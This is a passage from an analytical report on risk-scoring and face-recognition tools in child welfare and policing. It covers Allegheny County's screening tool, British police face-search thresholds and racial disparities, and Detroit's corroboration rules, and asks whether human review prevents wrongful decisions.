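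They mostly analyzed the model the county was using in July 2021, which they call Version 2.1. That label is hard to reconcile with a July 2019 start for Version 3, so the numbering may differ between accounts. They had the weights for the version in use in 2023 but not its data, so their figures may not describe the current tool.

The auditors changed one design choice at a time and measured the effect on families' scores and on the county's own measure of accuracy. They did not try to decide whether the tool was fair. They asked the county for comments in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. The ACLU of Florida says that the designers did not respond either. This report therefore has to take the county's position on each point from statements it made for other purposes.

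### The highest score in the household

The auditors imagined a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The 5-year-old is the alleged victim. The county's rule labels the whole family high-risk because of the 15-year-old's score, and the screener sees neither of the lower scores. The county could instead have shown all three scores, or only the alleged victim's.

One analysis of the tool compared six combinations of methods for presenting scores and counting outcomes. When every child kept an individual score, similar shares of Black and non-Black families fell at most points on the scale. Giving each household a single score raised scores for everyone, but more for Black households. Under the county's high-risk rule, 33% of Black households were labeled high-risk, compared with 20% of other households.

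The auditors used the county's definition, which counts a household as Black if the records listed anyone in the report as Black. Larger households are more likely to meet that definition and also more likely to contain one high-scoring child, so household size could explain some of the gap. But Black households also scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same number of children.

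The designers had mostly measured the tool's accuracy child by child, although the screener makes one decision per household. Assessing each child separately often gave the tool's best results. When the auditors tested the tool in ways closer to how staff use it, they sometimes found lower accuracy, more false alarms and larger racial differences.

The county argues that staff must assess every child and that an average would hide one child's danger. That is a good reason to look at all the children, but it doesn't explain why the screener should see only one number. Three separate scores would show the danger to the 15-year-old just as well, and would also show that the forecast for the alleged victim was low.

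The 33% and 20% figures don't prove that the tool made the county's decisions less equal. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap in investigations narrowed after the launch, which could have happened if screeners' decisions had been even more unequal without the tool.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Each point on the AFST's 20-point scale covers 5% of child records. Child safety doesn't dictate that group size, and in an earlier analysis Chouldechova and colleagues called the choice of 20 groups "not a principled decision". The model also doesn't determine that a household should be labelled high-risk at 18 instead of 17 or 19. A lower cut-off would send investigators to more families who don't need them, and a higher one would leave more endangered children without a visit. Choosing between those errors is a policy decision, and the county has changed its cut-offs more than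 once.

The designers made a similar choice when they set the threshold for deciding which variables to keep. In 2017 they called it "rather arbitrary" and said they had reached it by trial and error. The auditors point out that the threshold could have determined whether a parent's mental health diagnosis affected the family's chance of an investigation.

The county replies that hotline workers make the decision and can always override the tool. Overrides do limit the damage from a badly placed cut-off, since staff closed about a third of flagged reports in the first 17 months. But they don't justify where the cut-off is set, and a family whose child scores 18 is still investigated by default.

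### Records that families cannot change

Some of the AFST's variables, which the auditors call "ever-in" variables, record whether a person has ever been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits. These values never reset, so a parent who spent one night in the county jail 15 years ago and had the charges dropped is still recorded the same way as one who was convicted.

| | Black households | Other households |
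|---|---|---|
| Someone has ever been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Someone has ever been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Someone has ever been eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |
| Tool recommends an investigation, reports with five or more people | 47.4% | 30% |

When the auditors retrained the model without the ever-in variables, its accuracy fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Given 1,000 pairs of children, each pairing a child who was later removed with one who was not, the original model would rank 739 pairs correctly and the new one 737.

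The loss of accuracy from dropping the ever-in records, which families can't change, seems very small, but the benefit was modest too. In reports with five or more people, the racial gap in recommended investigations fell from 17.4 points to 15.6. Other variables, such as earlier child welfare reports, probably carry much of the same information, which would explain why accuracy and the racial gap both changed so little. Removing all the juvenile probation data had a larger effect on families with such a record. The share of them labeled high-risk fell by more than 10%, and accuracy again fell only to 0.737.

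The county set out its general defense in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Ethical Analysis* (2019), a response to a review it had commissioned. The county agreed with the reviewers that there would be "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". That is a serious argument for using a model instead of unaided judgment, if the model is much more accurate, but a weak one for using ever-in records, because the models with and without them are almost equally accurate. However, the auditors' measure is an average over all pairs, so it could hide a larger loss of accuracy among the few children at greatest risk.

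### Disability and the Justice Department

Version 2.1 also used three variables from public behavioral health records, such as whether the alleged perpetrator appeared in them. The auditors found pairs of people who were identical on everything the model used except that one variable. The person with the record scored zero to three points higher. Three points can matter, since they would turn a 15 into an 18. Parents who pay for private treatment probably don't appear in these records, so the variable partly measures who relies on public services.

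The county defended its use of disability data in early 2023, telling the Associated Press that the data "is predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need extra support, according to WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). The county also said it had sometimes removed such data when updating the model. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the designers, told the ABA Journal that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, on a computer or on paper, that leaves out parents' mental health and substance use.

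Critics can accept that disability predicts removal and still object to its use in the score. Robyn Powell, a law professor who studies the rights of disabled parents, argues that the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids screening criteria that single out disabled people. If Powell is right, such a criterion is illegal even if it predicts removal. And if the agency has removed children from disabled parents too readily in the past, disability will predict removal for that reason.

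Several people filed civil rights complaints about the AFST in the fall of 2022. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who filed one of them, says that the Justice Department officially opened an investigation in February 2023. The Associated Press also credits its own reporting with launching an investigation. The county told AP that it had not heard from the department, which declined to comment. *The Number That Knocks* (Project Milk Carton, July 2026), a newsletter critical of such tools, described the inquiry as still open and without public findings, but no official statement confirms this.

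### The Hackney family

Frank's complaint was on behalf of Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have disabilities that affect their thinking or memory. In October 2021 they took their 7-month-old daughter, who was refusing her bottle, to a hospital on a doctor's advice. Doctors diagnosed dehydration and malnutrition. A caller to the state hotline then said the parents had intellectual disabilities and didn't seem to understand how often to feed her. The county took the baby into foster care that November.

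According to Frank, when the Hackneys asked how to get their daughter back, a caseworker replied, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If this is accurate, someone was using the score after the stage when the county says it is no longer used, and was treating a forecast as a finding about the parents. That would be a reader's error, made worse by a design that counts disability as a risk.

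It is much less clear that the score led to the baby's removal. A screener without any tool might well have investigated a report about a malnourished infant. Ward (2024), in *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby*, describes a lawsuit about people's conduct. The Hackneys allege that a caseworker wrote down two or three feedings a day when the family had reported six to nine, and that a nurse told her she would not send the child home because the family "all seem to have disabilities". If this is true, the county's staff did not need a score to reach the same conclusion.

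In January 2024 a family court judge allowed the county to seek a permanent home for the girl with her foster parents. The foster family later received legal custody, according to WPXI's *Federal judge clears family's federal lawsuit against Allegheny County CYF*. On March 31, apparently in 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the Hackneys' suit against the county and six employees. The county does not comment on pending litigation.

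### The threshold for British face searches

British police faced a similar choice of cut-off in the face search of the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody pictures. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the search software with pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets. The testers searched for them among about 180,000 images, which included the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in the other 3,914.

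With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. Thresholds greatly changed the results of searches for people who weren't in the database. The last four columns of the table give the share of those searches that returned at least one face.

| Threshold | Finds a person who is there | False result, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
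| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

News reports often compare the 0.04% for white people with the 5.5% for Black people. The ratio is very uncertain, because the 0.04% probably comes from a single volunteer, but the difference is far too large to be chance. A strict threshold also creates a racial disparity in missed matches. At 0.90, the software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones. For an innocent person, a missed match is much less harmful than a false one.

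These percentages are rates per search, not false match rates, so they depend on the size of the database. The national database is about 100 times as large as the test database. If nothing else differed, a search at 0.80 for a Black person who wasn't in the national database would return about six false candidates on average. The true figure is probably nearer two, because a third of the test images showed Black people, while the arrest figures in the laboratory's report suggest that Black people make up about a tenth of the national database. The same calculation for a white person gives 0.1 or less.

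The laboratory also estimated who would be the top candidate in false results if police searched for the same mix of people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of these top candidates, although they are about 1% of those arrested. White men would be 29%, although they are about 69% of those arrested.

Police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey, citing internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that the chiefs reversed the decision the next month after forces complained that searches were producing too few leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%. At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 searches with a potential match to 3,500.

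The test results suggest that the police may have lost few correct matches, although the documents describe this as a serious loss. Suppose the threshold went from 0.80 to 0.90, the pictures were as good as the volunteers', and every match at the higher setting was correct. Then 140 out of 1,000 searches would find the right person at 0.90. About 152 of the people searched for would have been in the database, and the lower setting would have found about 151 of them. So of the 420 searches that stopped returning anyone, only about 11 would have found the right person at 0.80, and the other 409 would have returned only innocent people.

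Real police pictures are usually worse, however, and blur can lower the score of a correct match too. The higher threshold may have made police miss many more genuine suspects than this suggests. A count of how many leads from the lower setting turned out to be right would settle the matter, but none has been published.

Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) suggests that it was about 0.80 or lower, where the racial differences are large. It says that the search finds the right person more than 99% of the time at the operational setting, and in the test that happened only at those thresholds.

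The Home Office replies that human review and the need for other evidence protect the public. It has also bought a new algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. Home Office tests of an algorithm for a new national matching service will help decide its settings. Cognitec, which makes the current software, told Biometric Update that police are using version 5.5 when the latest is 5.9, and that upgrades have greatly reduced the bias.

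Human review can reduce the number of mistakes without reducing the inequality. If operators wrongly accept one in ten false candidates whatever their race, and the software returns 20 times as many false candidates for Black people, then 20 times as many wrongly accepted candidates will come from searches for Black people. This would happen even if the operators had neither automation bias nor racial bias. Here the software and the threshold were at fault, and police chiefs returned to the lower threshold after learning its effect.

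### Illinois and the children scored at 100%

Compared with Allegheny, the Illinois child welfare agency chose a target much closer to the harm it wanted to prevent. In May 2016 it signed a $366,000 contract for Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool from the Florida nonprofit Eckerd and a company called MindShare Technology. The tool scored children from 1 to 100 on their probability of death or serious injury. According to Project Milk Carton, which relies largely on reporting by the Chicago Tribune, the tool gave more than 4,100 children a probability of 90% or higher and 369 children under nine a probability of 100%. It did not flag some children whose deaths made the news. The agency's director ended the program in December 2017 because it did not reliably find the children it was meant to find.

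The scores can't have been probabilities in any ordinary sense. If 4,100 children each had at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, about 3,700 or more would have died or been seriously injured, and nobody could have missed harm on that scale.

Child deaths are rare, which is part of what makes them hard to predict and is why Allegheny's designers decided not to try. Suppose that 50 out of 100,000 children will die or suffer serious injury, and a tool catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging only 4% of the rest. It will flag 40 children who will be harmed and about 4,000 who will not, and it will miss ten. An accurate score for a flagged child would be about 1%. This is a good model by ordinary standards, yet it would give staff thousands of false alarms and still miss children whose deaths would be reported in the newspapers.

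Deference seems to have contributed little to the failure, because there were so many alerts that staff found them hard to use at all. The target was sensible but too rare to predict well, and the scale made weak evidence look certain. Errors in the agency's records may also have contributed, but the published figures aren't enough to separate their effect from the other causes. According to Project Milk Carton, a statewide evaluation published in 2022 found no evidence that the same tool reduced severe maltreatment.

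Los Angeles County had similar trouble with an earlier pilot, Project AURA, which identified 171 of the highest-risk cases but produced 3,829 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alerts were right. The county dropped it, but later tested a different model in three offices, reported improvements in child safety and adopted it permanently. AURA's failure therefore does not show that such tools cannot work.

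### Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

In 2013 Chicago's police began a pilot with a list of 426 people whom a model had rated at the highest risk of gun violence. The model relied heavily on arrest records to identify people who had been arrested with someone who was later killed. Police commanders were supposed to use the list to prevent violence, but they had little guidance on how.

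*Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, evaluated the pilot by comparing people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects in shootings.

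The list had some predictive value. Three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year were on it. Chicago had about 2.7 million people, so 426 names picked at random would probably have included none of the victims. People on the list were roughly 50 times as likely to be killed as the average resident. But more than 99% of the victims were not on it, so even a perfect program for those 426 people would have prevented very few killings.

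Readers were probably at fault here in a way they were not in Illinois. An officer who treats a high risk of being shot as evidence that a person shot someone else makes the same kind of mistake as one who treats a match score as proof of identity. The design made that mistake more likely, because it put likely victims and likely offenders on one list for people whose job is to make arrests. The data added to the problem. When the city's inspector general reported in January 2020 that the police had stopped using the scores, one criticism was that the model had counted arrests that never led to a conviction.

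## Do corroboration rules, training and human review prevent wrongful arrests?

Nearly all police agencies that use face searches tell officers that a match is only a lead and that an arrest needs other evidence. This instruction can keep a false match from leading to an arrest if officers know it, understand which evidence is independent of the match, and expect someone to check their work. In 2026, British inspectors examined how far police met these conditions.

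### What British inspectors found

HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in spring 2026 and published its findings that November. According to its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a possible match. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that these investigators were also more likely to request a search.

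The inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match, "which led to inappropriate investigative action", according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against facial recognition surveillance, paraphrases the report more harshly, saying that some officers treated the scores as entirely accurate and made no further inquiries. The inspectors could not establish whether the software's known bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

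The Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the national police database. A face recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users answered, so the true figures could be quite different. The survey also covered only people with access to the database, and a detective who receives a name from one of them may know even less.

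Training can teach an officer that a match is not legal evidence. The arresting officer in Reno said after a training session that he would not make the same decision again. But training is less likely to change how convincing a lookalike seems. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, and specialist face examiners still accept some strangers as matches. The survey's published results don't show how much training helps, because they don't compare the answers of people with and without recent training.

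Audits are supposed to catch officers who ignore the rule. Each force must check 1% of its face search records, and the National Police Chiefs' Council has figures on how many forces did so.

| What happened | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
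| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 of the 43 forces are known to have met the minimum, but some of the 22 may have done the audits without reporting them properly.

Even with full compliance, a small force's audits could easily find no mistakes. If officers mishandle one search in 100, a force that makes 1,000 searches a year would audit ten of them and have about a 10% chance of finding even one mistake. A force that makes 25,000 would audit 250 and have a 92% chance. Forces would do better to audit every search that led to an arrest, since mistakes do the most harm in those cases.

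Audits by Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, also found room to improve staff training, according to its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Further findings in August showed mixed compliance across a sample of forces, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

These findings weaken the Home Office's defense of its search software, because the Home Office had cited human review and corroboration as the protection against the software's racial bias. Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads work on the database for the police chiefs, told LBC that the chiefs were already strengthening training, supervision and monitoring.

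### Three wrongful arrests in Detroit

Detroit adopted stricter rules. Its police bought face recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet. In 2019 the city's Board of Police Commissioners approved a policy that let police use the software only to investigate violent crimes and home invasions. An analyst and a supervisor had to approve each match, and no match could be the sole basis for an arrest. Officers who broke the rules could lose their jobs.

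Detroit police have made three publicly known wrongful arrests after face searches. They arrested Michael Oliver in 2019, although his arms were covered in tattoos and the suspect looked different. They arrested Robert Williams in 2020, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*. A search had linked Williams to a 2018 theft from a Shinola store. Police then showed six photographs to a Shinola employee, who picked Williams. The employee had not been there during the theft and had only seen the surveillance video, so the identification was a second comparison of the same video with a face that the software had already found similar.

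In February 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking. She was eight months pregnant and spent 11 hours in custody, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The rule that a match was only a lead had existed for more than three years, but it did not prevent her arrest because police also had a lineup identification, which they could treat as corroborating evidence.

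That August, Police Chief James White announced new rules requiring officers to have evidence from outside the technology that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime", according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. In June 2024, the city settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 without admitting liability.

### What the settlement requires

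The terms are set out in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). They apply at several points between the search and the arrest:

1. The officer who requests a search must affirm that they have had training. Examiners must describe the quality of the probe image and reject it if it is unsuitable.
2. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on any lead.
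3. Police may not hold a lineup on the strength of a match alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
4. Police may not seek a warrant or make an arrest on a match plus a lineup identification. They need further evidence, such as DNA or phone location data.
5. Officers must attach a report on the search to any warrant request for a person it names.

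Under the rules for lineups, only real eyewitnesses may view the photographs, one at a time, and the officer who runs the lineup must not know who the suspect is. Police may not tell the witness about the face search or use the photograph that the search returned.

The rule against relying on only a match and a lineup matters because the lineup adds little evidence. In the earlier worked example, a witness's pick raised a lookalike's chance of being the culprit from 10% to only 14%. Phone data could add much more. Suppose that 80% of culprits' phones would show up near the crime at the right time, but only 1% of innocent candidates' phones would. Finding a candidate's phone there would multiply the odds of guilt by 80, raising the chance from 10% to about 90%. Phone data is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on what the person looks like.

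The ACLU (2024), whose lawyers represented Williams, argues that putting a match into a photo lineup "essentially creates a rigged lineup". Given the evidence police are known to have had, Detroit's rule would have prevented the arrests of Robert Dillon and Jalil Richardson. The more common rule, which bars an arrest on a match alone, would arguably have allowed both arrests, because witnesses had picked the two men from lineups. Witnesses also picked the suspect from a lineup in about half the cases on the ACLU's list.

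Officers applying the rule still have to judge what counts as independent and reliable evidence, and an officer who is already convinced by a match might accept weak evidence, such as the candidate living near the crime. The three sign-offs may also be less independent than they seem, because the directive has the first examiner "corroborate" the lead with the others, who presumably know what the first examiner concluded.

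The settlement has two means of enforcement that an ordinary policy lacks. Until June 2028, Williams's side can ask the federal court to enforce it, and the department may not propose weaker rules. Police also had to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a face search from February 2017 to August 2023, and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the audit but did not supply the findings, which could show how often officers skipped corroboration across the whole city, not just in the cases that led to lawsuits.

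### Better decisions or fewer searches?

After the settlement Detroit police almost stopped using face recognition. BridgeDetroit and Biometric Update give these figures:

| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 |
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

The department attributes the fall to policy changes that took effect in August 2024, but those can't explain all of it. At the 2023 rate, police would have made about 58 searches by the end of July 2024. They made only 28 in the whole year, so the decline had started before the changes. White's 2023 announcement and the three lawsuits may have made officers cautious before the settlement did.

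The searches also produced fewer leads. In 2020, about 60% of searches, or roughly 69, returned a possible match. In 2025, one of the nine did. If the chance were still 60%, a result that low would happen less than 1% of the time, so something had probably changed. Examiners may have become stricter, which would be an improvement in judgment. But the pictures may have been worse. The database may also have been smaller, because examiners now start with mugshots and need a supervisor's approval to request a search of the state's database.

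The ACLU's list includes no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's, but this is very weak evidence that officers now make better decisions, because Detroit now runs far fewer searches. If the city averaged 117 searches a year from 2019 to 2023, as it did in the three years with published figures, its three known wrongful arrests came from about 585 searches. At that rate, the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would have led to about 0.2 wrongful arrests even if officers were as careless as before.

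The rules, together with the lawsuits, reduced the number of chances to arrest the wrong person, but whether they made each search safer is unknown. Their effect on investigations is also unknown, because the department has no figures on how many arrests or convictions came from face searches. Police may have lost dozens of useful leads a year, or mostly bad ones. Victoria Camille, a police commissioner, told BridgeDetroit that the technology should be a "last resort", and Ramis Wadood of the ACLU said the number of searches should be zero. A detective with an unsolved murder might reasonably disagree with both, but would need better data to support that view.

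### State laws and what judges are told

At least 15 US states restrict or regulate police use of face recognition, according to BridgeDetroit. Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2024, limits searches to listed crimes, most of them serious. A search result can't be the sole basis for probable cause, and police need additional, independently obtained evidence. If courts count a lineup built around the search result as independent evidence, the law would not have helped Woodruff. Detroit's policy avoids this ambiguity by explicitly addressing such lineups.

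Other rules require police to disclose the search. New Jersey requires them to notify defendants, and the Detroit settlement requires police and prosecutors to tell defense lawyers, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Disclosure comes too late to prevent an arrest, but it can shorten the time an innocent person spends in jail. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told ABC News that people charged after a match and a lineup often face strong pressure to plead guilty. They can better resist that pressure if their lawyers know that the lineup came from a search.

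A judge who reads a warrant application could stop a mistake earlier, but only if the application mentions the facial recognition search. The application in the Ohio case *State v. Tolbert* did not mention it. Cleveland police were investigating a killing in February 2024 when software from Clearview AI, a company that has collected billions of photographs from the internet, led them to Qeyeon Tolbert. They got a warrant to search his home and found a gun. In January 2025 a trial judge barred prosecutors from using the evidence. The prosecutors appealed, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers published a brief supporting the defense in 2026.

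American courts that review such an omission usually ask whether the judge would still have found probable cause if the application had included the omitted information. If police had strong independent evidence, hiding the search may have no legal consequence. The threat of losing evidence therefore works best against police who relied almost entirely on the match, and those are the cases that matter most here. But it can't help anyone police arrest and release without a prosecution, because no trial court considers the evidence.

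Disclosing a match score to a judge can also backfire, because the judge may defer to the number as readily as an officer does. The officer in Dillon's case did tell the judge about the search, including the 93% figure, and the judge signed the warrant a day later. Detroit's report is better designed to avoid this problem. It must show the original probe image and any enhancements, list features that make the result less reliable, and explain that every result is false if the culprit isn't in the database. The directive doesn't require the report to include the match score.

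The report must also give the date of the candidate's photograph and the number and dates of that person's other photographs in the database. If a person has five photographs on file and only the oldest resembles the suspect, the other four are evidence that the match is wrong.

### Two reviewers under European law

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on them too much. Awareness alone probably does little, because in the experiments by Skitka and by Fysh and Bindemann, warnings and instructions did not stop people from following the computer's mistakes.

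The article's other, more concrete safeguard bars anyone from acting on an identification from a remote biometric system, a category that covers police searches of surveillance images, unless at least two qualified people have separately verified it. How much the second person helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. In Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, people accepted about 21% of the closest false matches. If errors were random, two reviewers would both accept 4.4% of these matches. But nearly everyone accepts some false matches. Suppose 40% of reviewers would accept each match in one half of the set and 2% would accept each match in the other half. The average would still be 21%, but two reviewers would both accept about 8% of the matches.

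| Number of reviewers who must agree | False matches accepted if errors fall at random | False matches accepted if some pairs are much harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |

A second reviewer is worth having under either assumption, but both columns apply only if reviewers don't know one another's answers. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, people followed another person's answer about as much as a computer's, so a second reviewer who knows the first said yes will catch fewer mistakes.

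The law also lets EU or national lawmakers drop the two-person rule for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate, so the requirement may be missing where a mistake could lead to an arrest. A separate article forbids police to make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the result of a search made after the event. This is similar to the American rule against arresting someone on a match alone, and police could get around it in the same way, by using a lineup.

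These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Biometric Update reported that the EU had provisionally agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission had proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. There is therefore no record yet of how the two-person rule works in practice.

### Britain's planned law

Britain has no specific law on police face recognition, but the government announced one on November 4, 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for the police and a new independent body to monitor compliance. In extreme cases, that body could seek a court injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules from using the technology, according to the Home Office. The government also plans a legally binding code of practice and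 independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.

The announcement gives more detail on live cameras than on searches after a crime. Its clearest new limit is that police may use face recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. This would not protect someone like Alvi Choudhury, whom police arrested after a search of stored photographs. The government has not yet written the binding code, which could make corroboration a legal duty.

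Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked what powers the regulator would have and whether it would have enough money and expertise. Biometric Update also reported that participants in the government's public consultation wanted regular audits, training on handling misidentifications and consequences for deliberate misuse. The inspectorate has recommended that every force have a local policy by mid-2027 and that mandatory training be in place by the end of that year.

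### Changing what the reviewer sees

Arrest rules apply after someone has accepted a match. Police could also change the review itself so that reviewers accept fewer false matches.

The simplest change is to hide the score, but the experimental evidence for this is mixed. Percentages had no clear effect on whom people chose, and a similarity rating may even have helped reviewers spot close calls. The evidence for hiding the order of the list is stronger, since fingerprint examiners favored whichever print came first even after researchers had shuffled the results. But shuffling slows the review, because the right face, if it is on the list, is usually ranked near the top.

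A detective needs the score even less than the reviewer does, because the reviewer has already used whatever information it contained by the time a name reaches the detective. Passing on "93%" can only encourage the detective to skip the other checks, unless it comes with an explanation of how often strangers score that high.

Another option is to have people record a judgment before they see the computer's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this kind of design in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people got advice from a simulated AI system. Some had to make their own decision first, ask for the advice or wait for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice with an explanation. However, participants least liked the designs that helped most, which is a practical problem for a police force that wants staff to follow such a procedure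 properly.

People who make their own judgment first can still be swayed by a wrong answer from software. The doctors in Goddard's experiment and the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study all committed to an answer before seeing the software's, and some still gave up a correct one. But a supervisor can at least see from the record that someone changed their mind, and in which direction.

In a face search, the reviewer can't judge a candidate until the software finds one, but can study the probe image beforehand. The reviewer can write down what it shows, such as a scar, the shape of an ear or the hairline, and which parts of the face are too blurred to use. Forensic scientists recommend a similar order of work for fingerprints and DNA, so that the suspect's sample doesn't influence what an examiner sees in the evidence. An officer who had written "no visible scar" before seeing Dillon's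 photograph would have found it harder to overlook the scar Dillon described on the phone.

A fingerprint error by the FBI shows why the second reviewer should not know the first one's answer. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI searched its database with a print from the investigation and received 20 candidates. An examiner matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed. Spanish police then matched it to another man. In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the US Justice Department's inspector general attributed the mistake partly to the unusual similarity of the two men's prints, which was more likely to occur because the database was so large. The examiner who verified the match also knew that a colleague had already declared it.

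No one can know whether a blind check would have prevented Mayfield's arrest, because the prints really were alike. Still, the case closely resembles a face search, and the examiners had far more training in comparing prints than most detectives have in comparing faces.

A police force could run a blind check by giving a second reviewer the probe image and several candidates without revealing whom the first reviewer chose, if anyone. Some of the sets should come from searches in which the first reviewer rejected every candidate, so that the second doesn't assume the culprit is among them. This need not be very expensive. British police make about 300,000 searches a year. If each took a second reviewer ten minutes, the checks would take 50,000 hours a year, or roughly 30 full-time jobs for the whole country.

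None of these experiments followed cases as far as an arrest. A procedure that halves the number of false matches people accept could still prevent few wrongful arrests if detectives already discard most of those matches, or if they trust the remaining ones more because two people have approved them.

### Does human oversight excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that such safeguards can do harm by making a bad tool look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the research suggests that they do this badly. Agencies can then use tools that would be hard to defend without human oversight, and when something goes wrong, the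 blame falls on the worker overseeing the tool instead of the officials who bought it or the company that made it.

British face searches fit this argument well. The Home Office and police chiefs kept using software they knew was biased and pointed to human review as the safeguard. Two years after the problem came to light, inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match needed corroboration. The Pinellas County sheriff's office likewise blamed Dillon's arrest on the people who used its system.

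The best evidence that people can correct an algorithm, when they have good information of their own and enough time to use it, comes from Allegheny County. Call screeners there often investigated families whose risk the tool had understated, even though they didn't know it was broken. Oversight rules don't always make a tool easier to keep, and Detroit's were so demanding that police nearly gave up facial recognition. If staff make better decisions on average with a flawed tool than without it, banning it would also harm people, though they would be harder to identify.

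Green wants to keep people in these decisions, but would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the tool suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, with evidence the public can examine. Allegheny would come fairly close to that standard, because it published its methods and gave outside researchers its data, although most of the evidence arrived after the launch. British police would fail it now. The inspectors found that forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from face searches, and only 12 of the 43 had shown that they completed even the 1% audit, which could reveal how often officers follow the rule.
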